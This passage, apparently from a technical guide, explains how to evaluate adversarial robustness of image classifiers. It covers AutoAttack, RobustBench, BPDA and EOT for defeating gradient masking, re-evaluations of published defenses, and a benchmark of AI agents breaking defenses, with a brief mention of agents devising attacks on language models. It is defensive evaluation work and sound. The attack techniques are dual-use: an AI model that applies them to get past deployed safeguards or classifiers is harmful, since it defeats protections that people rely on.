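Because the result depends so much on the attack's settings, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to run without tuning. Its core is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps of 2ε to explore the allowed images. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since then. After each halving, it restarts from the best image so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99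 steps, so the search becomes finer toward the end.

AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from one starting point.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that makes the target choose a given wrong class. It also tries nine classes.
- The Square attack, which makes random changes and uses only the target's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

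The Square attack doesn't need gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. The overall result still counts as white-box accuracy, because anyone who has full access to the model can also query it.

The attacks run one after another, each only on the images the target still classifies correctly. This gives the same result as taking the per-example worst case, but saves time by skipping images that are already broken. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this with the first two attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The target classified 46 of them correctly before any attack. Cross-entropy APGD broke 19, which left 27 out of 50, or 54%. APGD with the DLR loss then broke one more, which left 26, or 52%.

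The accuracies below, from Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, show why AutoAttack needs several kinds of attack. Each model is named after its paper's first author, and Madry's is a standard adversarially trained network.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
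| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On Madry's model, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and AutoAttack gains little by combining them. On each of the other three models, at least one of the four attacks fails badly. Targeted DLR is the most reliable attack across all the models, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

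Many papers still use AutoAttack as their main test. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, one earlier defense kept 49.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst case of several single-step, PGD and margin attacks, and 48.10% under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that, on its adversarially trained models, FAB and Square found no adversarial examples that the two APGD attacks had missed, as expected if the gradients are reliable. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense and don't consider it the strongest possible attack.

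### RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard applies AutoAttack to published defenses under fixed budgets. Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are generally not zero. Otherwise gradient attacks have nothing to follow, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- They give the same output every time for the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it complicates the definition of robust accuracy.
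- They don't run an optimization procedure on each input before answering, since computing gradients through one is difficult or very expensive.

These rules keep out defenses that AutoAttack would probably score too high. They would also exclude a defense of the same type that really works, which Croce and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. Developers must also publish a paper and share the model's weights with the organizers, who run the test themselves.

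AutoAttack can still miss examples on an accepted model, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found. RobustBench's downloadable model lists appear to use this lower figure. In 2026 the leading models on those lists were:

| Test set and budget | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
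| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson, 2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (Liu, 2023) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |

WideResNets are wide versions of ResNet, and Swin-L is a large vision transformer. MeanSparse modifies a model after training, and MIMIR is a training method.

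The models' ranking depends on which column is used. Bunzel ranks the MeanSparse models first by AutoAttack alone, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. The table's figures are 2.2 and 3.2 points lower, presumably because another attack found examples that AutoAttack missed. The lower figures are the better estimates of true robust accuracy.

The 0.12-point gap between the top two ImageNet models is too small to mean much. On the 5,000 images Croce and colleagues use in their sample ImageNet test, it would be a difference of six images.

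The lists also change slowly. The newest CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 count dates from 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, recorded the last update to RobustBench's code as March 2025. The lists may therefore omit a newer defense that is stronger than their leaders.

### Testing defenses that block ordinary gradients

Defenses that break RobustBench's rules need attacks that recover a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a technique for each kind of obstacle to recovering one.

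#### Steps with no useful derivative

Some defenses clean up or simplify the image before the network sees it. If a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.53 and 0.54 both become 0.5. A tiny change therefore has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real rounding when it computes the model's answer, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when it computes the gradient. If the defense is a network f applied to a cleaned image g(x), and g changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in is to treat g as if it did nothing:

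$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

In the rounding example, the attack computes the network's gradient at 0.5 and applies it to the pixel at 0.53. If the gradient is positive, the pixel moves up. Once the pixel passes 0.55, it rounds to 0.6, and the attack computes the next gradient there.

For a more complicated step inside the network, the evaluator finds a differentiable function that gives similar outputs and uses it as a stand-in when computing the gradient. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the stand-in for both the model's answer and the gradient, which worked far less well or not at all. An attack on the stand-in alone may find examples that don't fool the real defense.

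#### Random steps

If a defense randomly resizes or alters each image, the gradient from a single run may point the wrong way for the next one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws r_1, …, r_n:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_j}(x)$$

Suppose four draws of the defense's random numbers give gradients of +5, −2, +3 and +2 for the same pixel. An attack that used only the second gradient would lower the pixel, while one that used the average, +2, would raise it. The attacker needs to know how the defense draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw.

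For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every step of APGD. They also modify the Square attack so that it keeps a random change only if the change helps on average over 20 runs. They leave out FAB because it stops almost exactly where the target's prediction changes, so a little randomness can make the attack fail.

For a randomized defense, Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random numbers and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, the cause is probably an error in the attack, not the randomness. Once the attack works, the evaluator can gradually bring the randomness back.

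#### Optimization loops

Some defenses search for a "clean" version of each image before classifying it, such as the most similar image that an image generator can produce. Gradients computed through hundreds of search steps can vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by changing the variable that the attack optimizes. They write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defense's search g would leave unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack then adjusts z using the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, without computing gradients through the search.

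#### Attacking the whole system

A defense can have several parts, such as a filter, a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An example that fools the classifier is useless to the attacker if the detector catches it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) advises evaluators to attack the full defense where they can, and to keep the attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent on one well-chosen loss.

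Adding a separate loss for each part of a defense often makes the attack harder to tune. For detectors, one alternative is to pick a normal image from another class and perturb the original until its activations in a middle layer of the network nearly match that image's. The classifier is then likely to give the wrong class, and the detector is unlikely to flag the perturbed image. In other defenses, only one or two parts matter, and attacking just those is simpler and more effective than attacking everything at once.

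The final score must come from the complete defense, running as it would in use. An evaluator may leave out a part while searching for adversarial examples, but must put it back before counting successes.

### When standard attacks aren't enough

Following RobustBench's rules doesn't guarantee that AutoAttack will be accurate. Xiao's model replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the input cause large jumps inside the network. The model satisfies all three rules, but the Square attack lowered its accuracy by more than ten points beyond what the gradient attacks had. Croce and colleagues then ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

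AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run. The evaluator should build an adaptive attack if this warning appears, if the defense breaks one of the three rules, or if its developer trained or tuned it against the attacks in the suite.

Researchers disagree about whether standard tests can replace adaptive attacks. The RobustBench team argues that it can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks in most cases if it restricts which models it accepts. In the 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They at least partly broke all 13 published defenses they examined, though nearly all had already faced some form of adaptive attack. Existing techniques were enough each time, but no single strategy worked on all 13.

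The two positions mostly concern different defenses. RobustBench's best models are variants of adversarial training, which changes the weights but usually leaves an ordinary network that gradient attacks can test effectively. The 13 defenses used many other mechanisms. AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable way to compare adversarially trained models, though the MeanSparse results suggest it can be off by two or three points even on accepted ones. For a defense that works in a new way, a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness.

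Tramèr and colleagues begin an adaptive attack by reading the paper and the code and asking why existing attacks might fail. They write a loss that avoids that problem, run the attack, study the failures and try again. Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing any new attack on models known to be weak, since it is easy to write an attack that never works. Developers can help by publishing their code and weights. When Athalye and colleagues evaluated a set of defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

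### Certified accuracy

Even a well-designed adaptive attack can miss an adversarial example, and certified accuracy gives the lower bound that no attack can provide. On the same test images and at the same budget,

$$R_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; R_{\text{white-box}}$$

Simple arithmetic gives a certificate for the two-pixel classifier. Changing both pixels by at most ε can lower m by at most 4ε + 2ε = 6ε. The original image has m = 0.10, so at ε = 0.01 every allowed image has m of at least 0.04, and the target classifies all of them correctly. A failed PGD run at ε = 0.01 would not prove this, because PGD can miss images that the target gets wrong.

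The same calculation shows why certified accuracy can be too low. At ε = 0.018, it gives a lower bound of −0.008 for m, so it can't certify the image. But the second pixel starts at 0.01 and can't go below zero, so the true minimum is +0.008 and the image is safe. In a deep network, similar approximations at every layer can add up to a very loose bound.

Sometimes the two bounds nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested a model trained for provable robustness on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images therefore lies between these figures, which differ by 0.64 percentage points, or about 64 images.

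Carlini and colleagues note that most certification methods work well only on networks designed for them, as this network was. They add that the proofs cover only the images the evaluator checked, so the proofs can't guarantee that the model will withstand an attack on a new image.

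## Checking whether a white-box score is too high

A white-box score is too high if the attack fails on images that the model would misclassify under some allowed perturbation. This can happen because the attack runs for too few steps or maximizes the wrong loss. Gradient masking, in which the model's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that still exist, is harder to spot.

In the earlier two-pixel example, PGD fooled the classifier at a budget of 0.03 by moving the pixels to 0.53 and 0.00. If the developer now rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.01 before classification, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its random start at 0.52 and 0.01. The classifier still gets that image right, and the evaluator counts it as safe. But rounding doesn't change 0.53 and 0.00, so the classifier still gets the image with those pixel values wrong. Rounding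 has raised the measured accuracy without changing the true robust accuracy.

### How gradients become misleading

Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training, as the Inception v3 trained on single-step examples did. Other defenses mask their gradients because of how they are built, whether or not the developer intended it. Athalye and colleagues call this second case obfuscated gradients and found three forms of it.

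Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, and so does numerical instability, which can arise by accident. Xiao's model shatters gradients deliberately. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, and according to Tramèr and colleagues, its developers designed that step to destroy the gradient information that attacks use.

Random gradients come from defenses that draw new random numbers for each input.

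Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that run a network many times in a row, each time on the previous output. Each run multiplies the gradient by some factor. After 100 runs, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of the gradient, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

When masking is part of the design, an evaluator can usually find the responsible component in the code and work around it. Learned masking is harder to work around because there is no component to remove.

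### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A single-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than the white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
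- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

None of these should happen if the white-box attack is working properly. A search guided by useful gradients should beat blind guessing, for example.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran most of these checks on CIFAR-10 models. The table gives the accuracy of five of those models. The query-based attack is SPSA, which uses only the target model's outputs.

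| Attack | Trained on PGD examples | Trained on single-step examples | Gradient clipping | Adversarial Interpolation | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% | 93.0% | 91.5% | 87.0% |
| Single-step, 8/255 | 35.0% | 77.0% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 71.5% |
| Single-step, 16/255 | 17.0% | 88.5% | 39.0% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 73.5% | 67.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
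| PGD, no limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Query-based, 8/255 | 39.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The accuracy of the model trained on PGD examples falls, as it should, under stronger attacks and larger budgets, and AutoAttack lowers it only two points more than PGD does. The model trained on single-step examples is an extreme case of masking. A single-step attack makes it more accurate than it is on clean images, and a larger one increases its accuracy further. Running PGD would have revealed the masking at once.

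Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, two published defenses, are more dangerous because they also score high under PGD. Doubling the budget lowers their PGD accuracy by only 3.5 and 6 points, compared with 21.5 points for the PGD-trained model. Even with no limit on the budget, PGD fails on 4% of images against Adversarial Interpolation.

The black-box check is much less clear for these two defenses. The query-based attack beats PGD by half a point on each, which could easily be noise. Croce and Hein tested both on the full test set with Square, a stronger attack that also uses only outputs, and the warning sign appeared. Square left Adversarial Interpolation with 66.88% accuracy and Feature Scatter with 59.12%, while their cross-entropy attack, which used gradients, left 71.40% and 64.42%.

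Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the updates during training, shows none of the signs of an inflated score that Gomes measured. PGD beats the single-step and query-based attacks, larger budgets do more damage, and unlimited PGD breaks every image. Yet gradient clipping's 11.5% accuracy under PGD is too high, because AutoAttack lowers it to 0%. Gradient clipping does show another sign that Gomes suggests, a large gap between accuracy under single-step attacks and under stronger ones. But an undefended ResNet-18 also has a large gap in the same tests (43.0% under the single-step attack and 0.0% under PGD). So a large gap, though a good reason to distrust a single-step score, is little evidence about whether a PGD score is too high.

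### What a successful transfer attack proves

When a transfer attack beats the white-box attack, the white-box score is too high. A transferred example that stays within the budget and fools the target is one of the perturbations the white-box attack was supposed to search, regardless of how it was made. If the white-box attack failed on that image, it missed an adversarial example, and the image should not count as a success for the target.

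The evaluator should therefore add the transferred examples to the white-box result. Let w_i be 1 if the target withstands the white-box attacks on image i, and t_i be 1 if it withstands the transferred examples. Then

$$R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(w_i,\,t_i) \;\le\; \min\big(R_{\text{white-box}},\,R_{\text{transfer}}\big)$$

The middle term is still a white-box score, since an attacker who has the target's weights can also use surrogates.

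This comparison has to be made image by image, because the white-box score can be too high even when it is below the transfer score. Suppose white-box accuracy is 60% and transfer accuracy is 80% on the same 100 images. If five of the 20 images that the transfer attack broke are among the 60 that withstood the white-box attack, the white-box score is at least five points too high, and the corrected figure is 55%.

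RobustBench has applied such a correction. One defense on its CIFAR-10 list adds a block to an existing adversarially trained network. The combined network had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above the 66.56% listed for the original network. When evaluators also tested it on adversarial examples made on the original network, its accuracy fell to 64.20%. The added block had apparently made the network harder to attack directly without making it more robust.

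### Why the reverse inference fails

A white-box score can be too high even when transfer attacks do worse than the white-box attack, because both scores are only upper limits on true robust accuracy. If the white-box score is 47% and the transfer score is 89%, true robust accuracy is at most 47% and could be zero. Many papers use weaker transfer attacks as evidence that a defense doesn't mask its gradients and that its white-box score can be trusted, but the result doesn't justify either conclusion.

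Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. Their defense trains a network to keep its internal representations of different classes far apart. Their best CIFAR-10 model, which also used adversarial training, had 91.89% clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.03, it kept 46.7% under white-box PGD and 88.8% on PGD examples transferred from a VGG-19 network. They wrote that this was the expected trend and that the defense "therefore does not obfuscate gradients." The defense also passed two other checks: multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew.

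RobustBench now lists a model with this defense at 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.16% clean accuracy. Croce and Hein, who ran the test, give 32.32% as the robust accuracy originally reported for it. The fair comparison is with that figure and not with 46.7%, which came from a different model, since the clean accuracies differ.

Both of the original attacks were weak. The white-box attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε, so it could move a pixel by at most ε, half the width of the pixel's allowed range. The transfer attack used an undefended surrogate. When Mustafa and colleagues instead made examples on two adversarially trained networks, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 72.5% with one and 71.7% with the other. A better white-box attack could lower accuracy much further.

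Mustafa and colleagues may have been right that their defense didn't mask its gradients, even though they greatly overestimated its robustness. On the model that Croce and Hein tested, their 100-step cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 8.16% and their targeted DLR attack reduced it to 1.13%, while Square, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it only to 33.91%. The gradients were evidently useful to an attack that followed them for enough steps.

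*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) made the same inference about DiffPure, a defense that cleans images with a diffusion model. Square was less effective against DiffPure than AutoAttack, and the paper concluded that this showed "insensitivity to gradient masking." Later attacks lowered DiffPure's reported accuracy by more than 20 points.

A transfer attack that does worse than the white-box attack is therefore weak evidence at best that the white-box score is not too high. The evidence is slightly stronger if the evaluator used several good surrogates, because a strong transfer attack had a real chance of exposing a problem. Mustafa and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on one undefended network.

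### The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues studied all nine defenses published at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely and the other partly, within the budgets that the original papers had chosen.

| Defense, by first author | Test set | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy after the new attacks |
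|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0% |
| Ma | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 5% |
| Guo | ImageNet | Yes | 0% |
| Dhillon | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0% |
| Xie | ImageNet | Yes | 0% |
| Song | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9% |
| Samangouei | MNIST | Yes | 55% |
| Madry | CIFAR-10 | No | 47% |
| Na | CIFAR-10 | No | 15% |

The budgets differ, so the rows don't form a ranking. The table leaves out the adversarially trained versions of three defenses (Buckman, Guo and Song). Athalye and colleagues only partly broke one defense, Samangouei's. They say that its underlying idea offers no protection and that imperfections in how it works in practice hindered their attack.

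Both defenses with usable gradients rely on adversarial training. Na's kept only 15% accuracy, at about half the perturbation budget used for Madry's. Usable gradients make a white-box score easier to trust, but the score can still be low.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In their 2020 study, they still lowered the accuracy of all 13 defenses they chose, in most cases to the level of an undefended model. They picked the 13 before attacking them and reported every result, so they didn't leave out any defense that held up. They showed their results to the developers, and every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked. One team didn't reply.

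One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one. Many developers also claimed that combining their method with adversarial training improved robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defense masks its gradients so that the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples, the model learns little from that training.

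Xiao's model and one by Pang and colleagues, both from 2020, show how large the corrections could be. Xiao's model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10, but extra runs of Square reduced it to 7.40%. According to RobustBench, the adaptive attack from the 2020 study left 0.16% on another version of the defense that used adversarial training. Pang's model, trained with a replacement for the usual cross-entropy loss, fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%.

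The 13 also included ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), an earlier defense by Pang and colleagues that trains the members of an ensemble to give more varied predictions. Mustafa and colleagues list a version with adversarial training at 48.4% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01, and 30.4% with a budget of 0.02. Breaking ADP seems to have required only better optimization. Of the six kinds of improvement that Tramèr and colleagues describe, they mark only one for ADP, optimizing the loss with a better-suited algorithm or better settings, such as more steps. Papers that use ADP's original figures as a baseline therefore rely on overstated robustness.

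For ordinary adversarial training, the corrections are usually much smaller than 30 points. Madry's model, for example, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Developers were still making similar mistakes in 2024. The defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise, passes them through one network and combines predictions from several of its layers. Its developers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, which was close to the best known at the time.

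It combines the predictions using CrossMax, which is meant to stop any one layer from dominating. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across the layers. The final score for a class is the third-highest of the values the layers give it.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its developers' code and attacked it at 8/255. They used 100 test images and averaged ten runs.

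| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defense, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and averaging and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

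The fourth row contains the clearest evidence of masking. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting examples unchanged on the real defense. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell 21 points further than when they attacked the real defense directly with PGD, which shows that the direct attack had missed examples that fool the defense. This was a transfer attack because the examples were made on one model and tested on another, but the attacker had full white-box knowledge because the source model used the target's own weights.

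Zhang and colleagues show that two simple checks would have exposed the problem earlier. They plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. When they fixed the random numbers, the surface became much smoother, so the randomness was causing most of the spikes.

The other check was a unit test for attacks. The evaluator retrains only the target model's final layer so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then succeed on every image, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded on 60%.

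The developers also argued that the model wasn't masking its gradients. They started from a blank image and let an attack change it without limit until the model classified it as a cat, and the image took on catlike features. This often happens with robust models, and it also suggested that attacks could follow the gradients. But the developers were again treating a common property of robust models as proof of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can have such gradients without being robust, as this one did.

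### Purification with diffusion models

DiffPure adds noise to an image, which drowns out the attacker's perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The defense combines two forms of masking because it is random and passes the image through a network many times.

It also makes the exact gradient hard to compute, because the usual method keeps the intermediate results of every cleaning step in memory, and they don't fit. DiffPure's developers approximated the gradient instead and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

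Kang and Song (2023), in *DiffAttack*, avoided the memory limit and lowered accuracy by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another evaluation that used full gradients and measured DiffPure's accuracy at about 46.84%.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports the lowest accuracy for DiffPure, 42.75%. Its attack saves only the image and the random noise at each cleaning step, then works backward, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying the gradients together. This takes more computation, but the gradient is exact and the memory needed for it no longer grows with the number of steps. The attack also lowered the accuracy of a related defense, which cleans images with an energy-based model, to 6.08%.

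DiffPure therefore looks partly robust, unlike most of the defenses from 2018. Its score of 42.75% is close to the 44.04% of Madry's adversarially trained model, and its clean accuracy is higher (93.33% compared with 87.14%). But 42.75% is only an upper limit on DiffPure's robust accuracy, and that limit has already fallen by 28 points. DiffPure is also far behind the leading models on RobustBench.

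### When a corrected score is too low

A re-evaluation can also make a defense's white-box accuracy look too low. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues, who include contributors to the 2024 study, overstated the strength of their attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Their code ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. After k attacks, the total perturbation could be k times the limit of 8/255, and in practice it reached ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished examples to disk and check them with a separate program used only for that.

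Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. Some attack programs test the image after every step and stop as soon as the target misclassifies it. A randomized defense will occasionally make a mistake by chance, and the program records a success that might not happen again. Du and colleagues avoid this by running the final image through the defense 50 more times with fresh random numbers and averaging the outputs.

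When Du and colleagues checked DiffAttack in this way, DiffPure kept 61.57% accuracy, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and Song had published. The 15-point difference isn't all due to lucky successes, because Du and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and averaging 50 outputs also changes the defense being tested. Still, the difference shows that a score for a randomized defense means little unless the evaluator states how many runs it is based on.

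### AI agents as evaluators

Finding these flaws takes expert time, and there are far more defenses than experts willing to attack them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can do this work. They searched almost every paper posted to a large preprint archive over ten years, ended up with 51 defenses they could still run, and added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course.

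For each defense, an agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. The agent succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them falls below half its clean accuracy. A perfect score is unlikely under this rule because a few defenses really work. Madry's model, for example, keeps slightly more than half its clean accuracy even under AutoAttack.

The latest published scores are from July 2025:

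| Agent | Real defenses broken | Course defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest set of agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The first two agents do about equally well on the course exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defenses. An agent's results on tidy code are therefore a poor predictor of how well it will handle research code.

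An earlier version of the paper describes where the agents got stuck. It split the work into four stages, and the best agent at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, got the following number of the 51 real defenses through each one:

| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

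Many of the failures came from old or awkward code. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. In other failures, the agent didn't recognize masking. In one, a step had no gradient, so the agent wrote its own, which added up the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless. When a defense's obfuscated gradients misdirected the multi-step attack, the agent never found the right fix.

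Agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so these scores probably understate what they can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. This weakens the 2020 study's argument that adaptive attacks can't be automated, although inventing a better general attack is a different task from working out why one unusual defense resists attack.

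Evaluators can already use agents, because a success is easy to check. If the agent returns images that stay within the perturbation budget and fool the target, the old score was too high. The evaluator learns very little about the defense if the agent fails. In the early tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

### A routine for checking the score

The checks below start with the cheapest ones and with those that catch the evaluator's own errors.

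1. **Check the examples.** Save them to disk. Use a separate program to confirm that every one is within the budget of the original image, and run the complete defense on them. If the defense is random, use fresh random numbers and several runs.
2. **Check the attack.** Run it on the same network without the defense, where accuracy should fall to about 0%. For an unusual defense, also retrain the final layer for the unit test. An attack that fails either test isn't ready.
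3. **Raise the budget.** Accuracy should fall steadily and reach zero when there is no limit. If it levels off, repair the attack before going on.
4. **Try both simpler and longer attacks.** Compare a single step, many steps and random sampling on the same images. Then double the number of steps and change the loss. The first three results can expose masking, and the last two show whether the attack stopped too early.
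5. **Attack without the target's gradients.** Run Square, and transfer examples from the undefended network, from an adversarially trained network, and from copies of the target with each unusual component removed.
6. **Compare the results image by image.** Count every new success against the defense, even if the white-box attack did better overall. If there are no new successes, don't treat that as proof that the gradients are sound.
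7. **Look for the cause of any warning sign.** Fix the random numbers, take out one component at a time and plot the loss around a few images. Use BPDA for steps without a useful gradient and EOT for randomness. For a long chain of steps, compute the exact gradient by recomputing each step, or change the variable that the attack optimizes.
8. **Repeat from step 3 with the improved attack.** Stop when several different kinds of attack no longer find anything new. Report the per-example worst case over all of them as an upper limit, along with the attacks that failed.

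## Checking whether a transfer score is too high

A transfer score isn't wrong just because it is higher than the white-box score. It is too high if an attacker within the threat model could make better adversarial examples than the ones in the test. Under the per-example rule,

$$R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; R_{\text{allowed}} \;\le\; R_{\text{tested}}$$

where R_tested is the score over the surrogates and attacks that the evaluator ran, and R_allowed is the score over every surrogate and attack that the threat model permits. Nobody can compute R_allowed, but an evaluator can look for attacks that bring R_tested closer to it.

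Transfer tests tend to miss stronger attacks for a few reasons. The surrogates may be too different from the target, or the defense may have been trained against models similar to them. The attacks may be out of date, as they were for the defended Inception-ResNet v2, which newer attacks fooled 97.6% of the time. The attacks may also have been designed without knowledge of the defense.

### Surrogates unlike the target

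Whether a surrogate has a similar defense to the target can matter more than its architecture, which evaluators often use to choose surrogates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* includes a test of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using ordinary PGD at a budget of 4/255 on 500 ImageNet-type images that all the models classified correctly before the attack.

| Model used to make the examples | Success against the defended ResNet-50 |
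|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B | 7.0% |
| Adversarially trained ViT-B | 7.4% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 32.2% |

Adversarial examples made on the undefended ResNet-50 almost never fool the target, even though the two models have the same architecture. Examples made on the other three surrogates, which have different architectures (two are transformers), succeed at least about 17 times as often.

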